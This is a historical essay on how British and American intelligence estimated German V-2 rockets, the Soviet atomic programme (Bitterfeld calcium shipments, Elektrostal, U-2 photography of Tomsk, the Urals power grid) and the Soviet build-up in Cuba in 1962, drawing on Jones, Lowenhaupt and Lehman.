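Jones said he had all the details of the flying bomb's performance before Christmas 1943. American engineers used his figures to design fuses and predictors, which aim anti-aircraft guns ahead of a moving target. The attacks on London began in mid-June 1944, and even with seven or eight months' warning, the equipment was barely ready in time.

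### Blizna and the Polish Home Army

The first rocket left Blizna in November 1943, but reliable news of the trials did not reach London until the following March. One lead came from a message enciphered on the German Enigma machine and decrypted at Bletchley Park. According to Weapons and Warfare, it showed that someone at Blizna was interested in a crater 160 miles away. This was thought to be beyond the flying bomb's range, so Jones believed that he had again found evidence of the rocket. But a flying bomb had covered more than 150 miles in one German test, so the message alone could not have settled the matter.

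The Polish Home Army, the main resistance force in occupied Poland, supplied much more. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, describes how Home Army members watched for falling missiles, put agents inside the German camp and collected fragments with Germans close by. On 20 May 1944 a fairly intact rocket fell in marshy ground beside the river Bug. The Poles recovered parts of it and had scientists examine them secretly in Warsaw.

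In July a leader of the network cycled about two hundred miles with fragments and documents to an airfield that the Germans used only by day. A British transport aircraft landed there at night to collect him, but it sank into the mud and took off only on the fifth attempt. When he reached Britain on 28 July, he refused to tell British officers anything until he had reported to his own superior. He brought news that many of the rockets were bursting in the air. German records support this. In 57 attempts at Blizna up to mid-March, only 26 rockets left the ground, and only four came down in the target area.

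The British could estimate German rocket production from serial numbers in intercepted messages about rockets sent to and from Blizna. As with captured tanks, the gap between the lowest and highest numbers gave a rough idea of how many had been made. This was probably the main basis for the British belief, by 24 July 1944, that Germany had made about a thousand rockets.

The count of a thousand rockets by July 1944 was better than the previous autumn's estimate, when Sandys concluded that the Germans might already have made 500. Production at the underground factory did not begin until January 1944. The count is consistent with the total of 1,900 that Ruggles and Brodie used to test their first estimate from V-2 wreckage, since that total must be for a later date, after rockets had begun to fall on England or Belgium.

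### How a 12-ton rocket came to weigh 80 tons

Estimates of the rocket's weight were much less successful:

| Date | Source of estimate | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones's section | 40–80 tons | no figure in summary |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
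| November 1943 | Meeting of British scientists | 60–70 tons, judged possible | 10 tons |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | no figure | 3–7 tons |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 tons | about 1 ton |
| Actual | | 12.5 tons | just under 1 ton |

The actual launch weight is from Perring (2019), a reissued paper by a deputy director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, where British engineers reconstructed a V-2. The War Office's first estimate was close only by luck. The War Office imagined a rocket 95 feet long, about twice the true length, and seems to have assumed it burned solid fuel.

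The later estimates were too high mainly because nobody in London knew what the fuel was. Britain had done little work on liquid-fuelled rockets, so most of its experts assumed cordite, the solid propellant they knew. The objects in the photographs appeared to be 38 feet long and 7 feet across. A cylinder that size holds about 41 cubic metres, and that much cordite would weigh about 65 tons. The V-2 actually burned about four tons of alcohol and five tons of liquid oxygen, in tanks that took up only part of the body. The body was also only about 5 feet 6 inches wide. The error in width added about 60% to the estimated volume, which is too little to explain why the estimated weight was five to eight times too high.

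One prisoner, who said he had seen a small experimental rocket fly, told the British that the fuel was alcohol. He was right, but they had no particular reason to believe him over the other prisoners. Another prisoner thought the rocket might weigh 60 tons, which agreed with the experts' calculations.

Jones argued from this that a technical expert is another source, one "who spies on the laws of nature", and is as fallible as any other. His point also applies to agreement between experts. If ten scientists all assume that the rocket burns cordite, their similar answers are no more independent than ten reports that repeat the same rumour.

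The mistaken weight also misled the people searching for launching sites. A rocket of 60 tons or more seemed to need a huge mortar or some other large launcher, and probably a railway, and the British wasted a good deal of effort looking for mortars that did not exist. Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, thought that the firing sites would most likely have rail access and turntables. He drew attention to concrete platforms of this kind near Wissant, on the French coast, but admitted that no conclusive evidence connected them with the rocket. The Germans could in fact move an unfuelled V-2 by road and launch it from a simple platform of concrete or wooden sleepers.

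They did better at Watten, near Calais, where the Germans were building a massive concrete structure. Engineers and scientists did not know how the rocket worked, but they studied photographs and a model of the site and concluded that its builders meant to bring in large, heavy objects, process them and take them out again. They also thought that the building would handle large quantities of liquid. Sandys pointed out that nobody would choose a place so exposed to air attack for ordinary manufacturing. He recommended bombing the site, and American aircraft did so on 27 August 1943. The experts were largely right about the building's purpose. The Germans had intended to store, fuel and launch rockets there, and to make liquid oxygen.

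Cherwell's technical objection became weaker that autumn. Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, had visited the United States and seen pumps that forced liquid fuel into a combustion chamber. The British had expected to need heavy bottles of compressed air for this. After his return, Lubbock sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size seen in the photographs, and ten of the eleven members of a scientific committee agreed that such a rocket could carry one to five tons for 200 miles. But Cherwell was still thinking of a weapon of about 60 tons, and predicted that the rocket would turn out to be "a mare's nest". He was right to doubt a 60-ton rocket, and right that the Germans were developing a flying bomb, but neither was a good reason to reject the possibility of a lighter rocket.

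The British corrected their estimate of the rocket's weight only in the summer of 1944. Prisoners and documents captured in Normandy showed that the Germans launched the rocket from small platforms set into the surface of a road. These platforms were barely visible on photographs, and interpreters would probably have missed them without knowing where to look. On 13 June a rocket from Peenemünde landed near Malmö, in neutral Sweden. Two British officers examined the wreckage and found hints that it had carried liquid oxygen, not hydrogen peroxide as the British had assumed. Jones re-examined all the evidence on this basis and, on 10 August, reported a total weight of about 12 tons and a warhead of about one. Some of the experts disputed his figures, but the engineers at Farnborough soon confirmed them by reconstructing the Swedish rocket.

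In his 1947 lecture, Jones contrasted his prediction of 12 tons for the rocket's weight with the rocket experts' 80 tons. But his own section had given a range of 40 to 80 tons in June 1943, and in July 1944 he was still suggesting, based on craters, that the warhead weighed three to seven tons. He reached the right answer four weeks before the first rocket fell on London.

### What the absence of reports was worth

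Two disputes in the last weeks before the attack were about how to interpret missing evidence. On 25 July 1944 ministers asked whether an attack was imminent. Jones said that the Germans would first have to move their launching troops west, and that his section would have noticed if they had. He was right that the troops had not moved west.

On 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London no longer faced a threat of rocket attack, because Allied armies were overrunning northern France and Belgium. An intelligence officer at the headquarters of Britain's air defences objected that the rocket could still reach London from the western Netherlands. Nobody had found launching sites there, but that did not rule out an attack, because the Germans could build sites quickly and they were almost invisible from the air. Two days later a rocket launched from the outskirts of The Hague hit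 Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people.

Radar and sound-ranging equipment then proved too inaccurate to locate the launching sites, and photographs from high altitude showed almost nothing. But people living nearby could not miss the noise and smoke of a launch. Dutch observers counted nearly every rocket and reported to Britain almost at once. Within a few days the British knew that most of the rockets were coming from the suburbs of The Hague.

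## The Soviet atomic programme, 1946 to 1958

The Allies could count German tanks and rockets because they obtained some of them. The Soviet atomic programme produced nothing that outsiders could examine until its first test, in August 1949, left radioactive debris, which the US Air Force collected soon afterwards. Before that, American and British intelligence had to judge the programme by what went into it, mainly ore, chemicals, machinery and people.

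A state can make nuclear explosive either by putting uranium metal into a reactor, which turns a small part of it into plutonium, or by separating out uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. In the 1940s the first method took hundreds of tons of very pure metal, and the second took an enormous amount of electricity.

Most of the story comes from Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan District, the American wartime bomb project, and moved with the section to the CIA in 1947. He later wrote several articles about the section's work for the agency's classified journal. Like Ruggles and Jones, he described his own side's successes and failures. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the material behind two of the articles is not available.

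### Why calcium was a signature

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin to report that the town's former I. G. Farben works had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. According to the report, which Lowenhaupt quotes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, trucks took the calcium to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labelled for Zaporozhe, in Ukraine. The engineer believed that the calcium slowed down some process in the making of atomic explosive.

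He was right about the calcium and wrong about its use. Lowenhaupt's section already knew that Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist at the Auer company in Berlin, had used calcium to make uranium metal for Germany's unsuccessful wartime project. It also knew that Riehl and his team had gone to work for the Soviet Union. When calcium is heated with a uranium compound such as the fluoride, it takes the fluorine and leaves the metal:

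UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Eighty parts of calcium by weight release 238 parts of uranium, so a ton of calcium could in theory yield almost three tons of uranium metal. The analysts allowed for losses and assumed about two tons.

By mid-January 1947 other informants had confirmed the report and added to it. The Russians wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, twice the rate the engineer had described. The section then checked whether ordinary uses could explain the demand. During the war Bitterfeld had sold about 5 tons of calcium a month to makers of radio tubes, who used it to remove traces of air, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. American makers produced only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. (Steury gives this as the total American output, but Lowenhaupt's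 figure excludes atomic work.) The British made their own survey of ordinary uses in Britain and on the continent.

Wartime German uses of calcium add up to some 25 tons a month, so the quantity alone was weaker evidence than it might seem. The purity was much stronger evidence. Radio-tube makers had accepted metal that was 95% pure, and no ordinary customer needed distilled calcium. Makers of reactor fuel do need it, because tiny amounts of some elements, above all boron, absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The Soviet specification allowed less than one part per million of boron. A Bitterfeld engineer who had moved to the British zone sold his research papers to both the British and the Americans, and supplied samples. By late 1947 an American laboratory had found that the distilled calcium met American standards for atomic work.

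### Finding Elektrostal

The calcium was good evidence that the Soviet Union was making uranium metal, but the analysts still had to find the factory. One lead came from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Russians had flown to Moscow for a job interview without asking him first. They took him to Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of the city, where he met Riehl. He reported that Riehl was making uranium there in electric furnaces on a production scale. Krebs turned the job down, went home to East Germany and then fled to the West for fear of reprisals.

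Riehl's letters to Germany usually carried a Moscow post office box address, but his former secretary mentioned to a British agent that the latest one bore an Elektrostal postmark, dated 7 October 1946. The analysts searched their files for the town's name and found a British report that three wagons of uranium ore had gone there from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes the traffic as one ten-ton wagon every ten days, which matches the British report if the three wagons were a month's deliveries.

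Finally, a source with access to the Bitterfeld company's records produced a document showing that three wagons of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Post Box 3, Elektrostal. Krebs and the secretary had both learned of the town through Riehl, though not from each other, and the ore report and the freight record had nothing to do with him. From the personal reports alone, the analysts could not rule out that Riehl was running only a small laboratory, but a laboratory would not need ore and calcium by the wagonload.

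Lowenhaupt admits that he and his colleagues were "lucky — or wise" to settle on Elektrostal, because there were many other possible destinations. Zaporozhe, the destination on the label in the first report, turned out to be where the Russians were sending equipment from Bitterfeld's magnesium plant. Other reports mentioned air shipments to Leningrad, an electrolysis plant at Magnitogorsk, and distillation at Kiev or Dzerzhinsk. Some of these reports concerned plants the Russians were planning to build, so they did not necessarily conflict with Elektrostal.

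In January 1948 a British report placed the deported Bitterfeld scientists at "Sverdlov near Gorki". Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, dismissed it because there was no such town. Years later Lowenhaupt looked again and found that Sverdlov was an explosives factory in Dzerzhinsk, just west of Gorki, next to a chemical works that could have supplied a calcium plant. He thought the report might have been right.

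The Russians also kept changing the name of the customer on the shipping papers. By 1950 the address was just "APN 27301, Frankfurt/Oder". A returning prisoner of war, whom the Russians had assigned to that address by mistake, explained that this was a kind of military post office number. It belonged to a labour battalion that moved atomic goods between trains of different gauges.

### From calcium to reactors

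Welsh had recruited an agent at Bitterfeld who supplied monthly box-by-box lists of shipments and the Russians' changing specifications. According to Lowenhaupt, by 1948 the British knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Russians did. He thought the greatest danger to the agent came from Donald Maclean and Kim Philby, two British officials in the atomic and intelligence liaison with Washington who were working for Moscow. If they had exposed him, the Russians could have falsified the lists, but nothing in Lowenhaupt's account suggests that this happened.

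At the American rate of use, 30 tons of calcium would make about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In its report of 1 June 1947, the section concluded that the Soviet Union seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. It reasoned by analogy with Hanford, the American plutonium works, where each reactor ran at about 250 megawatts. But it added that the Russians did not have enough uranium for such a project, estimating that they had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserves. Two years later, the analysts used figures of 200 tons to load two such reactors and 500 tons a year to run them. At that rate, the uranium estimated in 1947 would have lasted only four or five years.

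In mid-1949 the evidence from calcium and from ore still conflicted. The Russians had an estimated 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for some 1,500 tons of uranium, but the analysts thought, based on the ore, that 850 tons of uranium was probable and 1,320 possible. They resolved the conflict mostly in favour of the ore. Their estimate assumed a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor or, alternatively, a heavy-water reactor, and treated any later reactors as part of the margin of error.

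American analysts had some reason for caution. A stock of calcium did not prove that the Soviet Union had the uranium to go with it, just as the parts for 18,000 flying bombs had not meant 18,000 bombs. But Soviet planners knew far more about their own ore than anyone in Washington did, and they were unlikely to order so much costly calcium unless they expected to have the uranium. The American ore figures were based on pre-war geological surveys. By 1946, as Steury explains, the Soviet Union was working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of, and it was prepared to use ore with a uranium content as low as 1 or 2%. In July 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed, but six months later it still said that it had too little information to revise its estimates.

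The forecasts of the first Soviet bomb moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| Actual test | 29 August 1949 | |

The January 1950 date was based on the American timetable. The United States had taken about 31 months to get from its first small reactor, in December 1942, to its first test, in July 1945. The June 1947 report assumed that the Russians had got no further than a small reactor of this kind, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. But their first reactor had started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Counting the same interval from that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the first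 Soviet test.

Lowenhaupt later realised that Bitterfeld had supplied a clue to the right starting date. In November 1946 the Russians sent limits on calcium impurities, based on theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic limits, because by then they had a working reactor. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to experiments with a small mock-up.

Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet programme, because the Russians had help from espionage, German scientists and published American reports, and knew that a bomb was possible. But the timetable worked very well for estimating the earliest date, except that the analysts chose the wrong start date. His criticism applies better to the most likely date. That estimate slipped to 1953, probably mostly because of the supposed shortage of uranium and a belief that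 export controls were holding the Russians back.

Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", saying it did not occur to him or his colleagues that the Russians might be basing their plans on good engineering information and that the ore estimates might be too low. Steury suggests instead that analysts with scientific training were used to hard data and uncomfortable with softer information from secret sources. This does not fit the Bitterfeld evidence very well, since much of it consisted of freight records and chemical analyses. The geological figures were softer, although they may not have looked it. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained a month after the test that the ore estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning. Steury also points to neglect, since none of the about 80 estimates that the CIA's main analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted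 to the Soviet bomb.

In 1956 the CIA learned that the first plutonium production reactor had been a graphite one of 100 megawatts, and that others had brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. The 1949 estimate was too high for the first reactor. The 500 megawatts inferred from calcium in 1947 was a better guide to where the programme was heading than the single reactor that the ore seemed to allow, but it was still too low. Bitterfeld had drawn up plans for a plant in the Soviet Union that would supply the raw material for calcium and whose capacity could be doubled. Lowenhaupt later thought that this was the clue to follow in judging the long-term plans, but nobody had followed it.

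### The German scientists write home, and return

Riehl's team was one of several groups of Germans in the programme. Penetrating the institutes was almost impossible, so British and American analysts relied on the scientists' letters home, hundreds of which they intercepted. Soviet censors cut anything technical but left in the weather and family news.

In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt describes how British analysts used these letters in 1951 to find a group of biophysicists under Hans Born. They compared the weather in the letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only a stretch of the Urals around Sverdlovsk fitted them all. A new arrival had also described his journey. He left a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, on the evening of 10 December and reached a large town on the 12th. The next day he travelled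 five hours by train and then two by bus. The analysts found one train in the railway timetables that fitted, from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym. Kyshtym made sense because its reactor had produced plutonium for the first bomb, and biophysicists could study the effects of radiation there. Returning prisoners later confirmed the location.

The letters also helped intelligence officers decide whom to approach when the Germans came home. The British and Americans called the effort Operation Dragon. Prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists began to return in mid-1954, and most of the scientists followed in April 1955. Several group leaders refused to defect, but many of their subordinates agreed. Riehl defected when he found that he could not keep the proceeds of his Stalin Prize. He and others described the uranium process at Elektrostal in detail. Members of other groups described the porous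 nickel barriers that the Soviet Union used to separate uranium-235. The Americans found the mathematics familiar and traced it to wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for Moscow inside the Manhattan Project. The National Security Archive (2018) has published some of the CIA's interviews from this period. In one, an eyewitness describes a blast near Semipalatinsk in late 1955, which analysts later identified as the first Soviet test of a two-stage thermonuclear weapon.

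The returning Germans could explain how processes worked but were less useful for locating plants. Several prisoners knew that scientists had visited the separation plant, but had heard of it only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk that people drank there. The scientists eventually identified it as Verkh Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk. The Russians had also kept the Germans away from secret work for up to three years before letting them go, so their knowledge was out of date.

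### U-2 flights over Siberia

In August 1957 the CIA sent U-2 aircraft, which flew too high for Soviet fighters, over atomic sites in Siberia and Central Asia. The best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide, so planners had to know where to look. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt explains how he chose the targets.

The most important suspected site was near Tomsk. A blacksmith who had worked in the city said local people joked about calling it "Atomsk", but he knew of no particular plant. Another man had heard of a secret enterprise that made "fillings" for atomic weapons, but his interrogator thought the man had a very poor memory and possibly a mental disorder. A German prisoner who had worked as a tailor north of the city was more convincing. He said that in the spring of 1949 some 12,000 convicts had passed through the local bathhouse within eight days and started work in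 a fenced area between two villages that he named. Officers from the construction staff came to his shop to have their uniforms fitted. His Russian supervisor had told him the site was to be an atomic plant.

The best evidence of the site's purpose came from a fur hat that a CIA officer obtained in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. American laboratories found uranium on the outside at 50 parts per billion. The uranium contained slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium does. It contained no detectable uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so it had not come from a reactor or bomb fallout. Together, these results pointed to a separation plant. The laboratories also found no plutonium on the hat, and Lowenhaupt concluded that the evidence was against a reactor.

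A U-2 photographed the site on 21 August 1957. The tailor had given the correct location, and the hat had correctly indicated a separation plant. But the complex also had one working reactor and two more under construction. Lowenhaupt had inferred too much from the absence of plutonium. The plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel was still unfinished, which may be why none had reached the hat.

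The other flights had mixed results. Lowenhaupt knew the location of the nuclear test ground near Semipalatinsk only to within about thirty miles, so he asked for the average position of the five largest explosions that seismic instruments had recorded and sent the aircraft over that point. It passed directly over the test ground, four hours before a bomb went off. Cloud hid the site near Krasnoyarsk. On Lake Balkhash, a U-2 found an unexpected new town of 20,000 people, which turned out to be the headquarters of an anti-missile test range. The photographs also covered some uranium mines that interpreters did not find for another year.

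Photographs also could not show how long each part of the Tomsk complex had been running. In the spring of 1958, a defector who had worked there as a construction soldier supplied many of the missing dates.

In September 1958, the Soviet delegation at a conference in Geneva showed a film of a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt describes how he compared the film with the U-2 photographs and recognised the Tomsk reactor. The Russians said that it turned 22% of its heat into 100 megawatts of electricity. At that efficiency it would have had to shed about 355 megawatts of waste heat, which needed only two cooling towers, since each could handle at least 200. Lowenhaupt had expected three working towers and counted four in the film. He took the fourth for a spare, and three working towers implied an efficiency of about 15%. This estimate depended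 on his guess about the spare, but experts who watched the film also saw none of the high-pressure equipment that a more efficient station would have. They concluded that the reactor's main purpose was to make plutonium, with electricity as a by-product.

### Reading the Urals power grid

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an electrical engineer in the CIA's nuclear energy division, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from *Ogonyok*, a Soviet picture magazine. It showed the control room for the Urals electricity network, in Sverdlovsk. Reeves had once run the Boston network from a similar room. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered the wall, but the censor had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

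The CIA wanted to know how much electricity reached the separation plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. The plant used gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium as a gas through porous barriers, and its output was proportional to the power it used (power demand is also one sign of an AI data centre). The agency also wanted figures for the plutonium works at Kyshtym and for a site at Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose it did not know.

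Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture* that Reeves started with one panel, which he identified as the Kama hydroelectric station. He recognised the way its transmission lines connected from a Soviet trade journal. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation south of Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from a power station near Chelyabinsk. He could identify more panels by following these lines on the wall. The panels for two power stations had eight and five dots on one side. A British delegation had counted the same numbers of generators at those stations in 1957, so the dots probably stood for generators. Large substations that no city needed probably belonged to the atomic sites.

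The Soviet press had reported two lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one arriving. A book for the network's fortieth anniversary gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk. He concluded that both lines went to the separation plant and only one continued to Sverdlovsk. The Americans had also sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union, and a photograph from one showed that the lines bypassed the nearest industrial city. Evidently the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two atomic sites.

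Reeves later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by former prisoners and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959 he put the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%, and consumption at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, give or take 30%. A U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July. Analysts judged from the equipment in the pictures that his figure was about 10% too high, which would put the true supply at roughly 910 megawatts, within his margin. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so they could not use the flight to check his figure for consumption there.

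### What the Soviet Union managed to hide

The Soviet authorities had designed the programme with foreign spies in mind. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, argued for putting the first plutonium works beside a lake near Kyshtym. Lake water could cool the reactor without cooling towers, which would give off clouds of steam, especially in winter. When somebody objected that the lake would be a landmark for enemy aircraft, Kurchatov replied that this part of the Urals was full of lakes of much the same shape.

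The authorities also tried to control what people knew and whom they could tell. They sent convicts who had built the plants to finish their sentences in the far north, and made soldiers sign 25-year secrecy agreements. Uranium had code names such as "lead" and "tar", which changed over time and differed between plants. A manager at the plutonium works recalled handing over boxes of the product without knowing how much they contained. Most messages between the plants and Moscow went by landline or microwave link, which were much harder to intercept than short-wave radio. Couriers carried the most sensitive production figures.

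Some of these precautions gave the analysts new clues. After the authorities closed an area, its villages disappeared from the official list of administrative centres, so anyone who compared successive editions could see the gaps. Lowenhaupt's colleagues used the list this way for Kyshtym and Krasnoyarsk.

The buildings were too big to hide from the air. By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had identified every Soviet centre for making plutonium or enriched uranium and had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into the diffusion plants. But it did not know how efficiently the plants used it, so its estimates of their output remained very uncertain.

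Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which use a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs. A pilot plant started work at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957, and a full industrial plant was complete there by 1964. That July an American estimate judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges, had gone home and patented the design in the West. Soviet officials regarded this as theft but decided not to protest, because protesting would have revealed that they were using centrifuges.

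## Soviet forces in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping an army to Cuba, with nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. American intelligence found the missile sites about five weeks after the first missiles arrived. By then it had counted only 8,000 to 10,000 of the about 42,000 Soviet personnel on the island, and it never located the nuclear warheads.

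The best early account is Lehman's *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), a postmortem written for the CIA's director within a month of the discovery of the missiles. Lehman was reviewing his own agency's work, but the CIA has since published many of the underlying reports and cables, including those in *Prelude to Crisis*, so readers can check parts of his account.

### Blank manifests and radar signals

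The National Security Agency had been intercepting communications about arms shipments to Cuba since 1960. *NSA and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Johnson and Hatch, 2014) describes intercepted messages about Soviet ships whose cargo manifests were suspiciously blank. When one of these ships docked at Mariel in early 1961, the agency overheard Cubans discussing the arrival of tanks. In July 1962 it reported that Soviet ships were making false declarations in port and declaring less cargo than they could carry. By late August it had counted 57 voyages in little more than a month.

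A blank manifest suggests that a ship is carrying weapons but does not show which kind. Even the presence of weapons was open to dispute, and on 29 August the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was still suggesting that the shipping probably reflected a planned increase in trade. On the same day, a U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba.

Photographs showed where the SA-2 missile sites were but not whether they worked. On 15 September the NSA picked up the first signals from a Spoon Rest, a radar used with the SA-2, and concluded that the missiles could now shoot down a U-2. It also heard Russian ground controllers directing Cuban pilots in heavily accented Spanish, so the Soviets were evidently helping to run the air defences as well as supplying them.

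None of this traffic concerned ballistic missiles. Johnson and Hatch acknowledge that signals intelligence gave no direct information about their arrival. The closest evidence Lehman found was a personal message, intercepted on 11 April, to a Russian in Cuba who had once been at the Kapustin Yar missile test range. This was weak evidence, and the CIA did not report it at the time.

### Filtering the refugees' reports

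Refugees and agents had been reporting missiles in Cuba since Fidel Castro took power. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity from before 1962, and according to Lehman every one was false or mistaken. Some people had reported intercontinental missiles before the Soviet Union sent Cuba any weapons. In *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, the CIA historian Keeley (2022) notes that other writers have criticized the CIA's agents for about 3,500 reports from 1961 and 1962 that were counted as inaccurate. Keeley objects that many of them were accurate sightings of anti-aircraft or short-range missiles.

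After so many false alarms, a new report of missiles meant little unless it included details that a frightened or hopeful observer was unlikely to invent. In February 1962 the CIA opened an interrogation centre at Opa Locka, near Miami, staffed by trained bilingual interrogators. The number of missile reports reaching Washington then dropped sharply. When the real build-up began, the centre supplied good descriptions of the arriving equipment.

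Between May and early October, the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington also checked 138 reports against aerial photographs. Only three described missile activity that analysts could not link to the SA-2s or to coastal defence missiles, and the photographs disproved all three. From mid-August, the CIA's analysts could not publish anything about missile bases until the centre had checked it.

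Photographs that explained earlier missile reports could also lead analysts to misread later ones. In late August, refugees' reports led analysts to mark four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. A U-2 then photographed a site for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles nearby, which seemed to explain the reports. A month later, the Soviet Union moved ballistic missiles into the same area. Lehman thought analysts might have assumed that any new reports from there referred to the SA-2s, although no such reports arrived.

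Soviet intelligence may have exploited this scepticism. Clark (2021), following an earlier article by Hansen, writes that it passed accurate details of the missile deployment to Cuban exile groups that it knew American analysts did not believe. The aim was to get true reports rejected, and the analysts did dismiss them.

### The estimate of 19 September

On 19 September the American intelligence agencies jointly approved a Special National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). It concluded that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American attempt to overthrow Castro. The agencies judged that medium-range missiles or a submarine base in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, and that the submarine base was more likely. But they thought either would be incompatible with Soviet practice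 and with Soviet policy as they understood it. The Soviet Union had not put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites, and the agencies expected it to recognize that missiles in Cuba would provoke a dangerous American response.

The estimate did not rule out missiles but gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether to read it as one chance in five or one in fifty.

John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed. He cabled his deputy several times during September from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He could not see why the Soviet Union would build such expensive air defences unless it wanted to stop the Americans from seeing something else, such as medium-range missiles. He was right, but his argument was weaker than it looks in hindsight. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply Indonesia with 14 SA-2 sites and no ballistic missiles, according to Lehman's postmortem.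 By mid-September analysts had confirmed only 12 sites in Cuba, which, by number alone, was about what a favoured ally might get.

Lehman's postmortem found that the estimate was "gravely in error" about how much risk the Soviet Union would take. He also thought that it gave too little weight to the speed of the deliveries and to the strong likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. The estimate still reflected the slow programmes for Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, in which local crews took over the weapons after training. Even the Indonesian programme had changed by August. Soviet crews had taken six of Indonesia's submarines on war patrols during its dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea.

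But Lehman pointed out that no report from anyone who had seen the missiles reached Washington before the 19 September estimate. The Los Angeles Times (1992), reporting on newly released files, wrote that analysts had discounted growing evidence. That describes the weeks after the estimate more fairly than the estimate itself. When it was written, the available evidence was mainly the scale and pace of the build-up, which also fitted a conventional defence of Cuba.

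Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, published in the CIA's journal in 1964. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that Kent knew the mental traps analysts face, but that knowing them was not enough. The CIA's later introduction to Kent's essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate "one of the greatest estimative blunders" in American intelligence. Keeley is more forgiving, noting that McCone had argued the opposite loudly and without evidence, and that the administration had not accepted it from him either.

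### The guarded area near San Cristóbal

The first large pieces of missile equipment probably landed at Mariel on 7 or 8 September. Trucks moved them at night and probably reached the sites near San Cristóbal, west of Havana, around 17 September. A U-2 might have photographed the equipment from then on, but none flew over the area for almost four weeks.

The lack of U-2 flights over western Cuba was largely the result of a decision in Washington. On 30 August a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and on 8 September the Chinese Nationalists lost one over mainland China. Two days later, at a White House meeting, Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, objected to long flights over Cuba. Officials replaced them with four shorter flights that avoided the known SA-2 sites, and therefore the west of the island. Bad weather then delayed the last of these flights until 7 October.

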